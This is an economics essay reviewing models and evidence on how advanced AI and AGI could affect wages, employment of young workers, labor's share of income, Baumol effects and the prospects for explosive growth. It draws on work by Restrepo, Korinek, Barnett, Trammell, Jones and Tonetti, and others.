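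The steady labor share has a similar weakness as evidence, because it comes from a period when people were nearly always the first to do new tasks. In a follow-up essay about horses, Tabarrok acknowledged that his argument was not a mathematical deduction. He argued that engines replaced horses completely because the two were perfect substitutes, and that people and AI are not. He added that people will own the AI and spend the gains partly on things that other people make. His conclusion needs both premises, but the history of tractors and printing presses cannot establish either for AGI.

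### Byrnes on a market that never settles

Byrnes thinks each side of this dispute relies on one sound principle and ignores the other side's. The first principle is that there is no lump of labor. When a population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people find productive new things to do and labor keeps its value. The second is the experience curve. When demand for a manufactured product grows, its price may jump, but manufacturers expand and learn, and each unit ends up cheaper than before.

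AGI would be labor made in factories, so both principles would apply to it. The first implies that an hour of AGI work should stay expensive, because AGI can always find another valuable thing to do. The second implies that it should become cheap, and Byrnes guesses that it would cost well under ten cents at today's prices. Companies profit by building more AGI while the price is high, which pushes the price down, and entrepreneurs, including AGIs, profit by finding new uses for AGI while the price is low, which pushes it up.

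With most products this process comes to an end. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, Byrnes explains, the price would rise until the factories caught up, then return to about where it began. But AGIs could found companies that need more AGIs, so Byrnes concludes that supply and demand would keep increasing each other and AGI would keep multiplying. He expects the world economy to grow by far more than 100 percent a year, which contradicts a third belief of most economists, that such growth is impossible.

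Whether the process ends depends on how quickly the value of AGI's work falls compared with its cost. Suppose an hour of AGI work costs $10 to supply and earns $20, and the cost falls by 20 percent each time the number of AGIs doubles. If an hour continues to earn $20, the profit from adding more AGI keeps growing. But if the earnings fall by 30 percent with each doubling, they meet the cost at about $3 after a little more than five doublings, and the expansion stops. Because there is no lump of labor, AGI will always find more to do, but that doesn't determine how much the additional work will be worth. Byrnes's argument holds only if that value falls more slowly than the cost.

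Byrnes repeated the argument in his post about economics training, and readers raised several objections. One was that a market can balance supply and demand at every moment while both are growing, and that economists are used to such cases. This is correct, but the dispute is mostly about the word "equilibrium", since Byrnes means that the price never settles.

Another reader cited Say's law, the idea that people pay for some products by producing others, and asked what would pay for new demand for AGI. Byrnes replied that when a human population grows, demand and production rise together for nearly everything, and he saw no reason why AGIs should be different. Say's law seems to support him here, since the output of existing AGIs can pay for more of them.

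A further objection was that people consume things for their own sake and AI does not, so an economy of AIs would lack final demand. Byrnes replied that an economy can run on ambitious projects as well as on films and cars, and that AGIs could pursue such projects whether or not their programmers had chosen them. He gave the example of Jeff Bezos, who dreamed of rockets as a child and now spends about $2 billion a year on his rocket company. The critic answered that the source of the money matters. If every listed company suddenly devoted all its funds to rockets, banks and bondholders would revalue what they owned, and the economy would collapse.

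This constraint holds as long as AI companies depend on human investors who expect a return, but it would not apply to AGIs that controlled their own factories and power plants. The objection therefore concerns who owns and directs the AGIs, and does not show that demand would run out.

Scarce resources are a more serious difficulty. One reader expected AGI to be held back by limited chips and electricity, and by research that has to proceed one step at a time. Byrnes answered that AGI needs no rare materials, since a brain runs on little more than sugar, water and oxygen, and that there is plenty of open land for solar panels. He compared AGI to a cyanobacterium, which can build a copy of itself in a day. But cyanobacteria do not fill the oceans, partly because they run short of nutrients. Byrnes accepts some limit, and writes that the race would go on until solar cells and factories covered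 the Earth. His argument gives a reason to expect very fast growth up to some physical limit, but his starting principles do not show how near that limit is.

Explosive growth would not guarantee people jobs. If an hour of AGI work stayed expensive, Byrnes says, people could keep a well-paid niche. If it became very cheap, they could not earn enough to eat, except perhaps in jobs where customers want a human. Those jobs could not support everyone indefinitely, because people would keep buying goods from AI while earning money only from one another. They would eventually run out of money unless they had another source of wealth, such as owning some of the AI.

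### The opposite mistake

Pessimists make the opposite mistake when they count the tasks AI can already do and treat the total as a forecast of unemployment. An accountant who hands nine of ten equally long tasks to AI can serve ten times as many clients. If lower fees bring in ten times as much business, no accountant has to leave the profession. If they bring in only three times as much, seven out of ten accountants have to find other work, but their former clients, who now pay less for accounting, may have money left over to spend on that work, like the family that bought cheaper shirts.

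The same reasoning can apply when AI does 99 percent of all the tasks in an economy. The remaining 1 percent could employ nearly everyone if people can learn those tasks and buyers want far more of that work. Employment might therefore stay high almost until AI could do everything, and high employment before that point would be weak evidence about what would happen afterward.

The unemployment rate could stay low even under full automation, because people without savings or benefits may have to work for less, like the doctor whose pay fell with the price of compute.

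### What happened to young workers

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of American workers through June 2026. It finds no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while it grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

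Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers rose in occupations that depend more on knowledge gained from practice.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that these patterns prove AI caused them. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or account for rising interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

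French data are similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the study's figure at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. However, fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

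*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Growth was weaker among people under 30, but also among those without a bachelor's degree, whom one would not expect a writing and coding tool to affect first. The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people had more trouble getting jobs in highly exposed occupations, though workers in those occupations lost or left their jobs about as often as workers elsewhere.

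Together, these studies make it plausible that AI has made it harder for young people to start some careers. They are weaker evidence of its total effect on employment, because AI could raise the demand for labor in one place while replacing workers in another. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet determine the total effect, since too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

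None of these findings tests what would happen with AGI. The American and French studies compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, but AGI would leave no unexposed occupations to compare with or move into. Steady total employment does not favor either side, since optimists and pessimists can both expect people to have work while there are things machines cannot do. Measuring how long people keep a new task before AI takes it over would be more informative. If that time fell from decades to months, reinstatement would be failing, even if total employment had not yet dropped.

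## What people would be paid if AI could do every job

Suppose AI eventually learns new tasks as quickly as people do, so that no work needs a human. Economists' formal models of such an economy differ on whether wages would rise, stay the same or fall below the cost of food. Nearly all the models assume that a competitive market pays workers their marginal product, so the differences must come from their other assumptions.

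The economist Philip Trammell explains in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025) why theory alone does not determine whether wages would rise or fall. In almost any model, full automation greatly raises output and greatly lowers workers' share of it. If output grows twentyfold while labor's share falls from 60 percent to 3 percent, the average wage does not change. If output grows only tenfold with the same fall in labor's share, the average wage halves.

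### Restrepo's model: workers earn the compute they save

In Restrepo's model, either people or AI can do any piece of work, and AI needs a certain amount of compute to match an hour of human effort. AGI means this amount is finite for every kind of work. Restrepo includes even therapy, arguing that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch.

He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work keeps increasing or its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. He calls work supplementary if the economy can grow forever while the amount of it stays the same and its price stays moderate. He suggests that academic economics may be an example.

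In an example economy, each unit of output requires one hour of farming and one hour of building. AI needs one unit of compute to replace an hour of farming and three to replace an hour of building. People can work 100 hours in total. Without AI, they produce 50 units of output, or half a unit per hour.

As compute becomes available, AI takes over the farming and people move into building. Their 100 hours of building then limit output to 100 units, however much food AI grows, so firms start using additional compute for building. The same happens with every bottleneck, just as AI eventually makes wine as well as bread in Restrepo's earlier example.

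Once AI does some of both jobs, a unit of output takes four units of compute, and each hour of human building saves three. Output is therefore (*Q* + 3*L*)/4, where *Q* is the amount of compute and *L* the hours of human labor. This formula adds compute and labor, whereas many models of today's economy multiply machines and labor, so that more machines make each worker more productive. Here, another data center raises output, but a builder's hour still saves three units of compute, which could produce three quarters of a unit of output. Competition between employers sets the wage at that amount.

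| Compute | Output | Wage per hour | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 325 | 0.75 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 25,075 | 0.75 | 0.3% |

In general, a worker's wage equals the output the economy could produce with the compute needed to replace that worker. Wages stay positive because compute is never free, but labor's share of income approaches zero. If computing capacity reached the 10^54 operations per second mentioned earlier, labor's share would be less than one part in 10^26.

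This limit also applies to supplementary work. The cost of compute caps a potter's pay, as it capped the doctor's in Smith's example, and potters can keep working as potters only because they earn less than the cap.

Wages can still grow in the version of the model where AI also does scientific research. Technology then grows at the growth rate of compute divided by a number that measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 10 percent a year and that number is 2, technology and wages grow by 5 percent a year and output by 15 percent. Because output grows faster than wages, labor's share of income goes to zero even though wages rise without limit.

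That share might not vanish if people insist on human work for its own sake. In *Discussion* (2025), their comments on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian doubt that compute could ever replace athletes. Restrepo replies in his slides that even an infinitely valued art form would support growing wages only for a select few. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Trammell shows that if people tired of machine-made goods quickly enough, they could end up spending nearly all their income on one another's work. Trammell does not expect this, because going to a concert takes time away from other entertainment, and if machines made that entertainment far better, people might not go to the concert even if it were free.

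### Would average wages really rise?

The builders in the example earn 50 percent more than before AI existed. Restrepo proves that, in his model, average wages can never be lower than they were without AI. If a representative tenth of the workers in the example moved to a zone without AI, their ten hours of work would produce 5 units there, as they did before AI. In the AI economy, the same hours earn 7.5 units. If these workers could produce more in the zone than they earn outside it, moving them there would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must earn at least as much outside the zone as they would produce in it.

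The proof covers the average, and some groups can still lose. Restrepo's results also depend on four premises.

- Constant returns to scale: doubling every input doubles output. Otherwise a small zone might produce less per person than the whole economy once did, for example because its members could not specialize as much.
- Competitive pay: employers pay workers what they add to output.
- No scarce inputs other than compute and human skill. A zone that needs land has to outbid the AI economy for it.
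- Compute that grows without bound. This drives labor's share to zero and automates every bottleneck, but the result about average wages does not need it.

Thompson and colleagues question all four assumptions. Rare earth minerals could limit growth whatever AI can do. As people get richer, they also shift their spending toward things like health care and entertainment, but a model with constant returns in both production and consumption rules out this shift. Great inequality could give the shareholders of AGI firms overwhelming political power, and workers might then stop receiving their marginal product. Compute may not keep growing, since the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent around the turn of the century to 4 percent in 2015–2018. If compute stopped growing, people would keep a larger share of income.

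Their most important objection is that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, although today's workers already use machines that do part of the work. Suppose AI can farm long before it can build, and compute is plentiful. Food then costs almost nothing to produce, everyone works in building, and the wage is 1 unit per hour. When AI can build too, the wage drops to 0.75, a 25 percent pay cut for every builder. Restrepo's theorem still holds, because 0.75 is more than the 0.5 they would earn with no automation.

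Restrepo himself describes such drops. If firms have plenty of compute and are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut a group's pay. If they have the algorithms and are waiting for compute, workers move out of automated tasks gradually. Compute seems scarce now. In a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more than it did three years earlier, although the world has much more compute. Better models have made each hour on the chip more useful.

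### Why wages might peak before full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the rise and fall of wages in more detail. It ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. In those tasks, one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labor. Only people can do the remaining tasks.

As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, automation raises output but crowds people into fewer tasks. With ten times as much capital as labor, people stay scarcer than machines until machines can do about 91 percent (ten elevenths) of all tasks. Wages peak earlier; in one of the paper's calculations, they rise steeply until machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) derives a similar peak for a broad class of models with constant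 returns. In these models, wages are highest when labor's share of income is between zero and one, and the share that maximizes wages depends only on capital per worker.

More saving can delay the fall in wages because it adds capital, which makes workers relatively scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
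|---|---|
| Automation continues at its historical pace, and some tasks always remain | They keep rising along with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Machines quickly learn many tasks, but some always remain | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 as capital accumulates |

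Whether some tasks will always remain for people depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be. Korinek and Suh think there might be, since a brain can do only so much computation. If there is a limit, wages will eventually collapse no matter how much people save.

The apparent conflict with Restrepo comes mostly from the models' different starting points. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages after full automation equal what people would earn with no machines and the same general level of technology. Restrepo's theorem allows this, even though wages collapse from their peak, because it shows only that workers won't end up worse off than they would be without automation.

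How far wages would fall is much less certain. Trammell argues that Korinek and Suh's equations do not determine it, because a modeler can hold different numbers fixed while letting machines become perfect substitutes for people, and each choice leads to a different final wage. He writes that Korinek confirmed in discussion that nothing in particular justified the choice he and Suh made.

### Competition for land and energy

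Restrepo's no-AI zone requires no land, but farms, houses and data centers all need it. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) adds a fixed factor (an input, such as land, that investment cannot expand) and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion.

Suppose output is *Y* = *A* · *L*^0.6 · *K*^0.3 · *W*^0.1, where *A* is technology, *L* is labor by people and AGIs together, *K* is capital and *W* is land. Doubling labor, capital and land doubles output, because the exponents add up to one. But the supply of land is fixed, so in practice only labor and capital grow. The wage is the marginal product of labor, 0.6 · *A* · *L*^(−0.4) · *K*^0.3 · *W*^0.1.

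| What grows a hundredfold | Change in the wage |
|---|---|
| Labor | −84% |
| Labor and capital | −37% |
| Labor, capital and land | None |

The first row matters if AGIs multiply faster than other capital. Barnett points out that the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the US railroad network would be very hard. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) adds that AI that perfectly replaces labor lowers its own rental price. Investors would then have a reason to build railroads instead, which would move the economy toward the case in the second row.

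In the second row, the wage returns to its old level if technology, *A*, improves by about 58 percent, which would take 46 years at 1 percent a year. AGI could improve technology much faster than that, and Barnett thinks wages may well rise for many years. But each further hundredfold increase in labor and capital requires another 58 percent improvement, and he argues that innovation must eventually reach physical limits. Even 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

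Food becomes much less affordable than the 37 percent wage cut suggests, because land rents rise 63-fold in the same example. An hour's pay then rents only a hundredth as much land as before. Someone who used to spend 5 percent of her pay on the land that grows her food would now need five times her entire pay to rent the same land. The 58 percent improvement in technology does not help, because it raises rents and wages by the same proportion. To afford food, she would need technology that grows it on much less land, or AI that runs on land and energy that people don't want.

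Before the industrial revolution, starvation put a floor under wages. When pay fell below subsistence, the population shrank and labor became scarce again. AGIs would remove that floor, because they would keep labor plentiful as long as their work covered their running costs. Barnett expects those costs to be lower than a person's.

He guesses a 1 in 3 chance that wages will crash below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. The equations don't produce a date. He doesn't predict that people will starve, since they could live on dividends, government welfare or charity.

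Trammell is less worried about land. Only a small part of today's income goes to the owners of natural resources, so he thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation unless the economy changes enormously. If land's exponent were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the hundredfold expansion would lower wages by only 9 percent. However, Barnett's formula keeps land's share of income constant. If the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs is below one, meaning they cannot easily replace it, land's share will grow as it becomes relatively scarcer, and wages will fall further.

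When Korinek and Suh give a fixed factor a tenth of income, wages peak after about 10 years and then fall, even in their most favorable scenario. After 25 years, people are no longer scarcer than machines, although some tasks always remain for them. The shortage of the fixed factor discourages investment, so capital grows too slowly to keep up with automation.

Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages fails if land is scarce, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He also observes that wages and land rents combined would still rise, more than ninefold in the example. He takes comfort in this because "we own these other factors just as we own labor," but that ownership premise does not hold for a tenant.

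### When investors stop equipping workers

Workers need equipment as well as land, and optimists usually assume that workers will get more equipment. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) prove that better technology raises average wages if production has constant returns to scale, markets are competitive, interest rates stay the same, and machines do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. The result holds whichever jobs the technology takes over.

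Herbert Simon had published a simpler version in 1965, as Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) points out. Suppose an economy makes only bread, and a loaf sells for $1. Each loaf takes 60 cents of labor (0.03 hours at $20 an hour) and 40 cents for the use of capital. A new oven reduces the labor to 0.02 hours, so a loaf costs 80 cents to make. Bakers then expand and compete for workers until the wage reaches $30 and a loaf costs $1 again. Wages would also rise if the oven saved capital instead. Investors gain nothing extra because, at a constant interest rate, savers are always willing to pay for another oven.

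Simon saw one exception. Suppose the oven reduces labor to 0.02 hours but needs 50 cents of capital per loaf. If the rush to buy ovens makes capital scarce and raises this cost to 70 cents, only 30 cents are left for labor, and the wage falls to $15. Caselli and Manning mentioned this possibility but did not see why new technology would raise interest rates. The economist Ben Moll commented under the Digitopoly post that he, Restrepo and Lukasz Rachel were working on a model in which the result fails because capital is harder to supply.

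AGI could raise the return on capital by giving investors an alternative to equipping people. In one of Trammell's models, they can buy either equipment or robots that do everything a worker does. If the capital exponent is the usual one third, they end up giving each worker, human or robot, equipment worth half the price of a robot. Suppose people have $200,000 of equipment each before robots arrive. If a robot costs $50,000, investors move their money into robots until each worker has $25,000 of equipment. Wages halve, and the return on capital quadruples. If a robot costs $3.2 million, equipment per worker can grow to $1.6 million, and wages double. But this happens only if savers keep investing while the return on capital falls to a quarter of what it was.

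People often ask why anyone would hire them if a robot could do the same work for a few cents of electricity. Trammell replies that, with constant returns, that electricity would produce something valuable, so the power plant's owner could charge a lot for it. In his view, the question assumes decreasing returns, as when land runs short. He thinks economists make the opposite mistake. They tend to assume that more capital must help workers, and forget that investors can move capital out of industries that employ people and into fully automated ones.

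Barnett commented under Trammell's post that the two of them had given almost exactly the same conditions for falling wages. This puzzled another reader, because Barnett had made falling wages sound likely, while Trammell had made them seem to require an odd combination of assumptions. Barnett answered that he found the assumptions fairly plausible. Trammell said he might be the more pessimistic of the two overall, because capital could shift away from workers even if land stayed plentiful. A year later, in his essay for Forethought, Trammell wrote that wages rise in the most straightforward models but could also fall to zero.

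Caselli and Manning acknowledge that their result may not cover robots that equal or surpass people. The result depends on labor being the input that nobody can manufacture, which is why workers receive the gains from better machines. With human-equivalent robots, their method predicts that wages and all prices fall to zero, creating an economy of "total abundance." They note that no economy could reach that state instantly and that their model does not describe the transition.

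### The case of the horse

Horses are the best-known workers that machines replaced almost completely. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark writes that England still had about 3.25 million working horses in 1901, long after the steam engine arrived, because railroads and factories created more hauling for them to do. Later engines could do that hauling themselves, and by 1924 fewer than two million horses were left. Clark points out that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage was too low to pay for the horse's feed.

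Barnett fears that what happened to horses will happen to people, and the horses' fate contradicted no economic theorem. Caselli and Manning's theorem guarantees that better technology benefits at least one type of worker. If we count horses as workers, the theorem held, because people gained.

Simon noted that the supply of horses soon fell when demand did, because owners bred fewer of them, but that the number of people looking for work does not adjust like that. People therefore could not count on a smaller workforce to keep their wages up.

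Another difference, the economist Alex Imas said in the interview with Patel, is that buyers of hauling didn't care who did it, but buyers sometimes want a person to do the work. In an experiment by Imas and colleagues, people paid much more for a unique art print if a human had made it. The premium shrank when there were 500 copies. Imas said nobody has the data to tell how many jobs this preference would protect.

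The most important differences between people and horses are in property and political power, not work. Horses owned nothing, and their owners decided whether to keep feeding them. A herd with its own pasture could have ignored the engine and lived as before, much like the people in Restrepo's no-AI zone. Many people own homes, land or shares, and could live partly on what these earn. People can also vote for governments that tax the owners of AI or reserve land for food. But many people have no assets, and many cannot vote in free elections. If AI makes its owners as powerful as Thompson and colleagues fear, voters may also have less influence when they most need it.

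## Baumol effects: slow sectors, growth and the price of human work

If AI could do every job, workers might lose a great deal. The outlook changes if some work improves slowly or stays with people, a case economists analyze using Baumol effects, named after the American economist William Baumol. Skeptics of very fast growth cite these effects to argue that slow sectors will hold the economy back, while optimists about jobs cite them to argue that the work only people can do will become well paid.

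### Why haircuts become more expensive

A Beethoven string quartet takes four musicians about as long to play today as it did two centuries ago, but musicians now earn far more. Baumol and William Bowen made this example famous in their 1966 study of the performing arts. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* explains that a quartet that kept its old pay would lose its cellist to a better-paying career.

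Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned this into a model with two sectors. Output per hour grows steadily in one and stays the same in the other. Workers can move between the two, so both have to pay the same wage.

Suppose an hour of work produces either one lamp or one haircut, the wage is $20 an hour, and there are no other costs. A lamp and a haircut sell for $20 each. If lamp makers become 2 percent more productive each year and wages keep pace, after 35 years a lamp maker produces two lamps an hour and the wage is $40. A lamp still costs $20, but a haircut costs $40, because barbers could otherwise earn $40 an hour making lamps. After a century, a haircut costs about as much as seven lamps.

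How many haircuts people buy depends on their tastes. If they always spend half their money on each product, half the workers stay in each sector, so the number of haircuts stays the same while the number of lamps keeps growing. If people instead insist on one haircut for every lamp, workers have to move into hairdressing. After 35 years two thirds of them cut hair, and after a century 88 percent do. In this case, the economy's growth falls from 1 percent a year at first to 0.7 percent after 35 years and 0.2 percent after a century, and eventually approaches zero.

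Baumol considered only one of his assumptions essential, that an activity's technology largely determines which sector it belongs to. A person buying an air conditioner doesn't care how much labor went into it, so manufacturers can keep using less. In teaching and live music, he wrote, the labor is "itself the end product."

### What prices and spending show

The historical record mostly fits the model. Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, found that American industries with slow technological progress between 1948 and 2001 had clearly rising relative prices and falling relative output. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* reports that clothing, food and televisions became cheaper relative to other American consumer goods and services between 1990 and 2020. It also describes the objection that statisticians may miss improvements in services. If hospital stays cost more but cure more patients,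 part of the price increase reflects better care.

For AI, the most relevant question is whether people spend a larger or smaller share of their income on a product that becomes extremely cheap. This depends on the elasticity of substitution between that product and others. If the elasticity is below one, the share shrinks.

Computers offer a test. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that a chip now holds 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. Computers' share of all income in American private business rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as an elasticity below one predicts. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Charles Jones notes that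 a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

This is good evidence that more computing alone does not produce explosive growth. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because people still did most kinds of work during the past fifty years of computing.

### How much a slow sector limits output

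When the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output behaves like the average speed of a trip. Suppose a driver covers 120 miles at 60 miles an hour, which takes two hours. If the first 60 miles took no time, the trip would take an hour, and the average speed would only double. If the first 108 miles took no time, the other 12 would take 12 minutes, and the average speed would rise tenfold.

If half of spending goes to products that AI makes and the other half to products that can't be made more efficiently, output can at most double, no matter how productive AI becomes. If the share of spending on AI-made products is 90 percent, output can rise at most tenfold.

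| Productivity in the automated part | Output if half of spending is on automated products | Output if 90 percent is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times higher | 1.8 times higher | 5.3 times higher |
| 100 times higher | 1.98 times higher | 9.2 times higher |
| Unlimited | 2 times higher | 10 times higher |

These figures assume that everyone stays in their old job. If AI replaces all the workers in the automated half, they can move to the slow half and double its workforce. The slow half then produces twice as much, and total output rises to four times its original level instead of two. If AI automates 90 percent, the slow part gets ten times as many workers, and output can rise a hundredfold. These are upper limits on the gain from moving workers, because they assume that people did all the work at first and that a former accountant can do a nurse's job as well as existing nurses.

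The result also depends heavily on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI had unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, and nobody changed jobs. Output would rise by 18 percent with an elasticity of 0.3, by 50 percent with 0.5 and by 238 percent with 0.75. With an elasticity of one or more, it would rise without limit. They use 0.3, partly because many studies find an elasticity below one between machines and workers, and tasks should be even harder to substitute for each other.

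Even if there is a limit on how much output can rise, output could reach it quickly. Doubling over fifty years takes growth of only 1.4 percent a year, while doubling over five years takes about 15 percent. Someone who cites Baumol to rule out a burst of very fast growth therefore also needs to show that automation will be slow.

### Growth when automation continues

Machines keep taking over new tasks, so the slow part of the economy shrinks. In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model that treats AI as the latest stage of this process. Automation increases the share of income that goes to machines, but it also makes machine-made products cheap, and if the elasticity of substitution is low, people spend a smaller share of their income on them. The two effects can roughly cancel, which helps explain why growth and labor's share of income have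 been fairly stable despite so much automation. Growth can remain limited even when automation is nearly complete, but it can become explosive if AI fully automates both production and research.

In that model, the pace of automation is given. Jones and Tonetti add feedback between automation and research, each of which speeds up the other. They estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. They also estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in productivity would not have happened.

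For these estimates, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each task was automated in each decade. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the 3.6 points drop to 0.1.

The March 2026 version of the paper simulates two futures, in which machines throughout the economy improve either as quickly as they have in private business as a whole or as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

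| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2 percent a year | 4.2 percent a year |
| Growth later | 2.5 percent in 2075 | 6.1 percent in 2030, 9.6 percent in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but only after about 75 years | Growth explodes, and income becomes infinite before 2060 |
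| If people must always do 3 percent of tasks | Growth eventually falls to a low rate | Growth eventually falls to a low rate |

No real economy can have infinite income, so this result means only that nothing in the model stops growth from accelerating. The low rate in the last row depends on the model's assumption that people get 0.5 percent better at their own tasks each year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose partly by introspection.

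Slow growth in the coming decades could still lead to much faster growth later. In a middle case, some human task always remains, but the share of such tasks shrinks toward zero. If machines improve as they do in private business, growth in this case eventually approaches 19 percent a year. The acceleration is so gradual that incomes in 2060 would be only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

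The projections have changed between drafts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites projections that output would be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable after 2100. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), written in July, gives 13 percent growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario, up from 9.6 percent in the March version. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent, because automation could come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

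Jones and Tonetti regard their two scenarios as extremes, but both assume a pace of automation based on the past. If AI learned new tasks much faster than any earlier machine did, the outcome could fall outside that range. Their model would still describe how weak links limit output, but its dates would be wrong.

### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments for and against explosive growth, which it defines as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year, roughly ten times today's rate. It gives three arguments in favor. First, AI workers could improve technology as well as produce goods, so doubling the machines would more than double output. Second, AI workers could multiply quickly. Third, even a single wave of automation could cause a surge in output if it happened within a few years.

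The argument about multiplying workers does not depend on new technology once suitable AI exists. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that each AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on how much computation a human brain does and what that computation cost on the hardware of the time. If those workers are as productive as the average American worker, and the economy saves and invests at least 20 percent of its output, production grows by more than 30 percent a year. Western countries have often saved that much, and several East Asian countries have saved considerably more.

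This calculation has no slow sector, because AI workers replace human ones in every job. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss bottlenecks separately, as one of nine objections. Others include regulation, scarce land and energy, and a preference for goods made by people. They complain that many of these objections come without numbers. For example, someone who says energy will limit growth should estimate how much growth the available energy allows. The weak-link objection is more quantitative, since it implies a definite limit on output whenever the elasticity of substitution is below one and part of the economy cannot improve.

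Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that widespread automation followed by explosive growth was about as likely as not by the end of the century. They warned against putting much confidence in this estimate, partly because it extends economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

Their view conflicts less with Jones and Tonetti's than the headlines suggest, because growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do the last essential tasks. The two views differ mainly on when that will happen, which depends more on AI and robotics than on economics.

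### Pay in work that AI does not do

The same arithmetic that limits growth also raises pay in the slow sector. Suppose again that the elasticity is 0.5 and AI raises productivity without limit in half of the economy. Output doubles, and AI's products become so cheap that nearly all spending goes to the slow half. If people do all the work there, their share of output rises from half to all of it, so their pay quadruples. The workers whom AI replaced also earn four times as much if they can move to the slow half, but they earn nothing if they can't.

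High pay for the remaining work doesn't require such a low elasticity. With an elasticity of 2 and AI a hundred times as productive, output would rise thirtyfold, so the slow half would hardly limit growth. Pay in the slow half would still rise more than fivefold if no new workers could enter it. This rise in pay disappears only as AI's products become nearly perfect substitutes for human work.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the next few years. In its model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work. Other workers, such as electricians, do the same work as before. The paper compares three scenarios for 2030 with an economy without AI.

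| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and more than doubles productivity in the tasks it affects. GDP grows by 15 percent a year, although the elasticity is only 0.5. Demand for wiring and nursing increases as the economy gets richer, but few office workers can quickly become electricians or nurses, so pay in those jobs rises. Total labor income is almost the same as without AI, so nearly all the additional output goes to the owners of capital.

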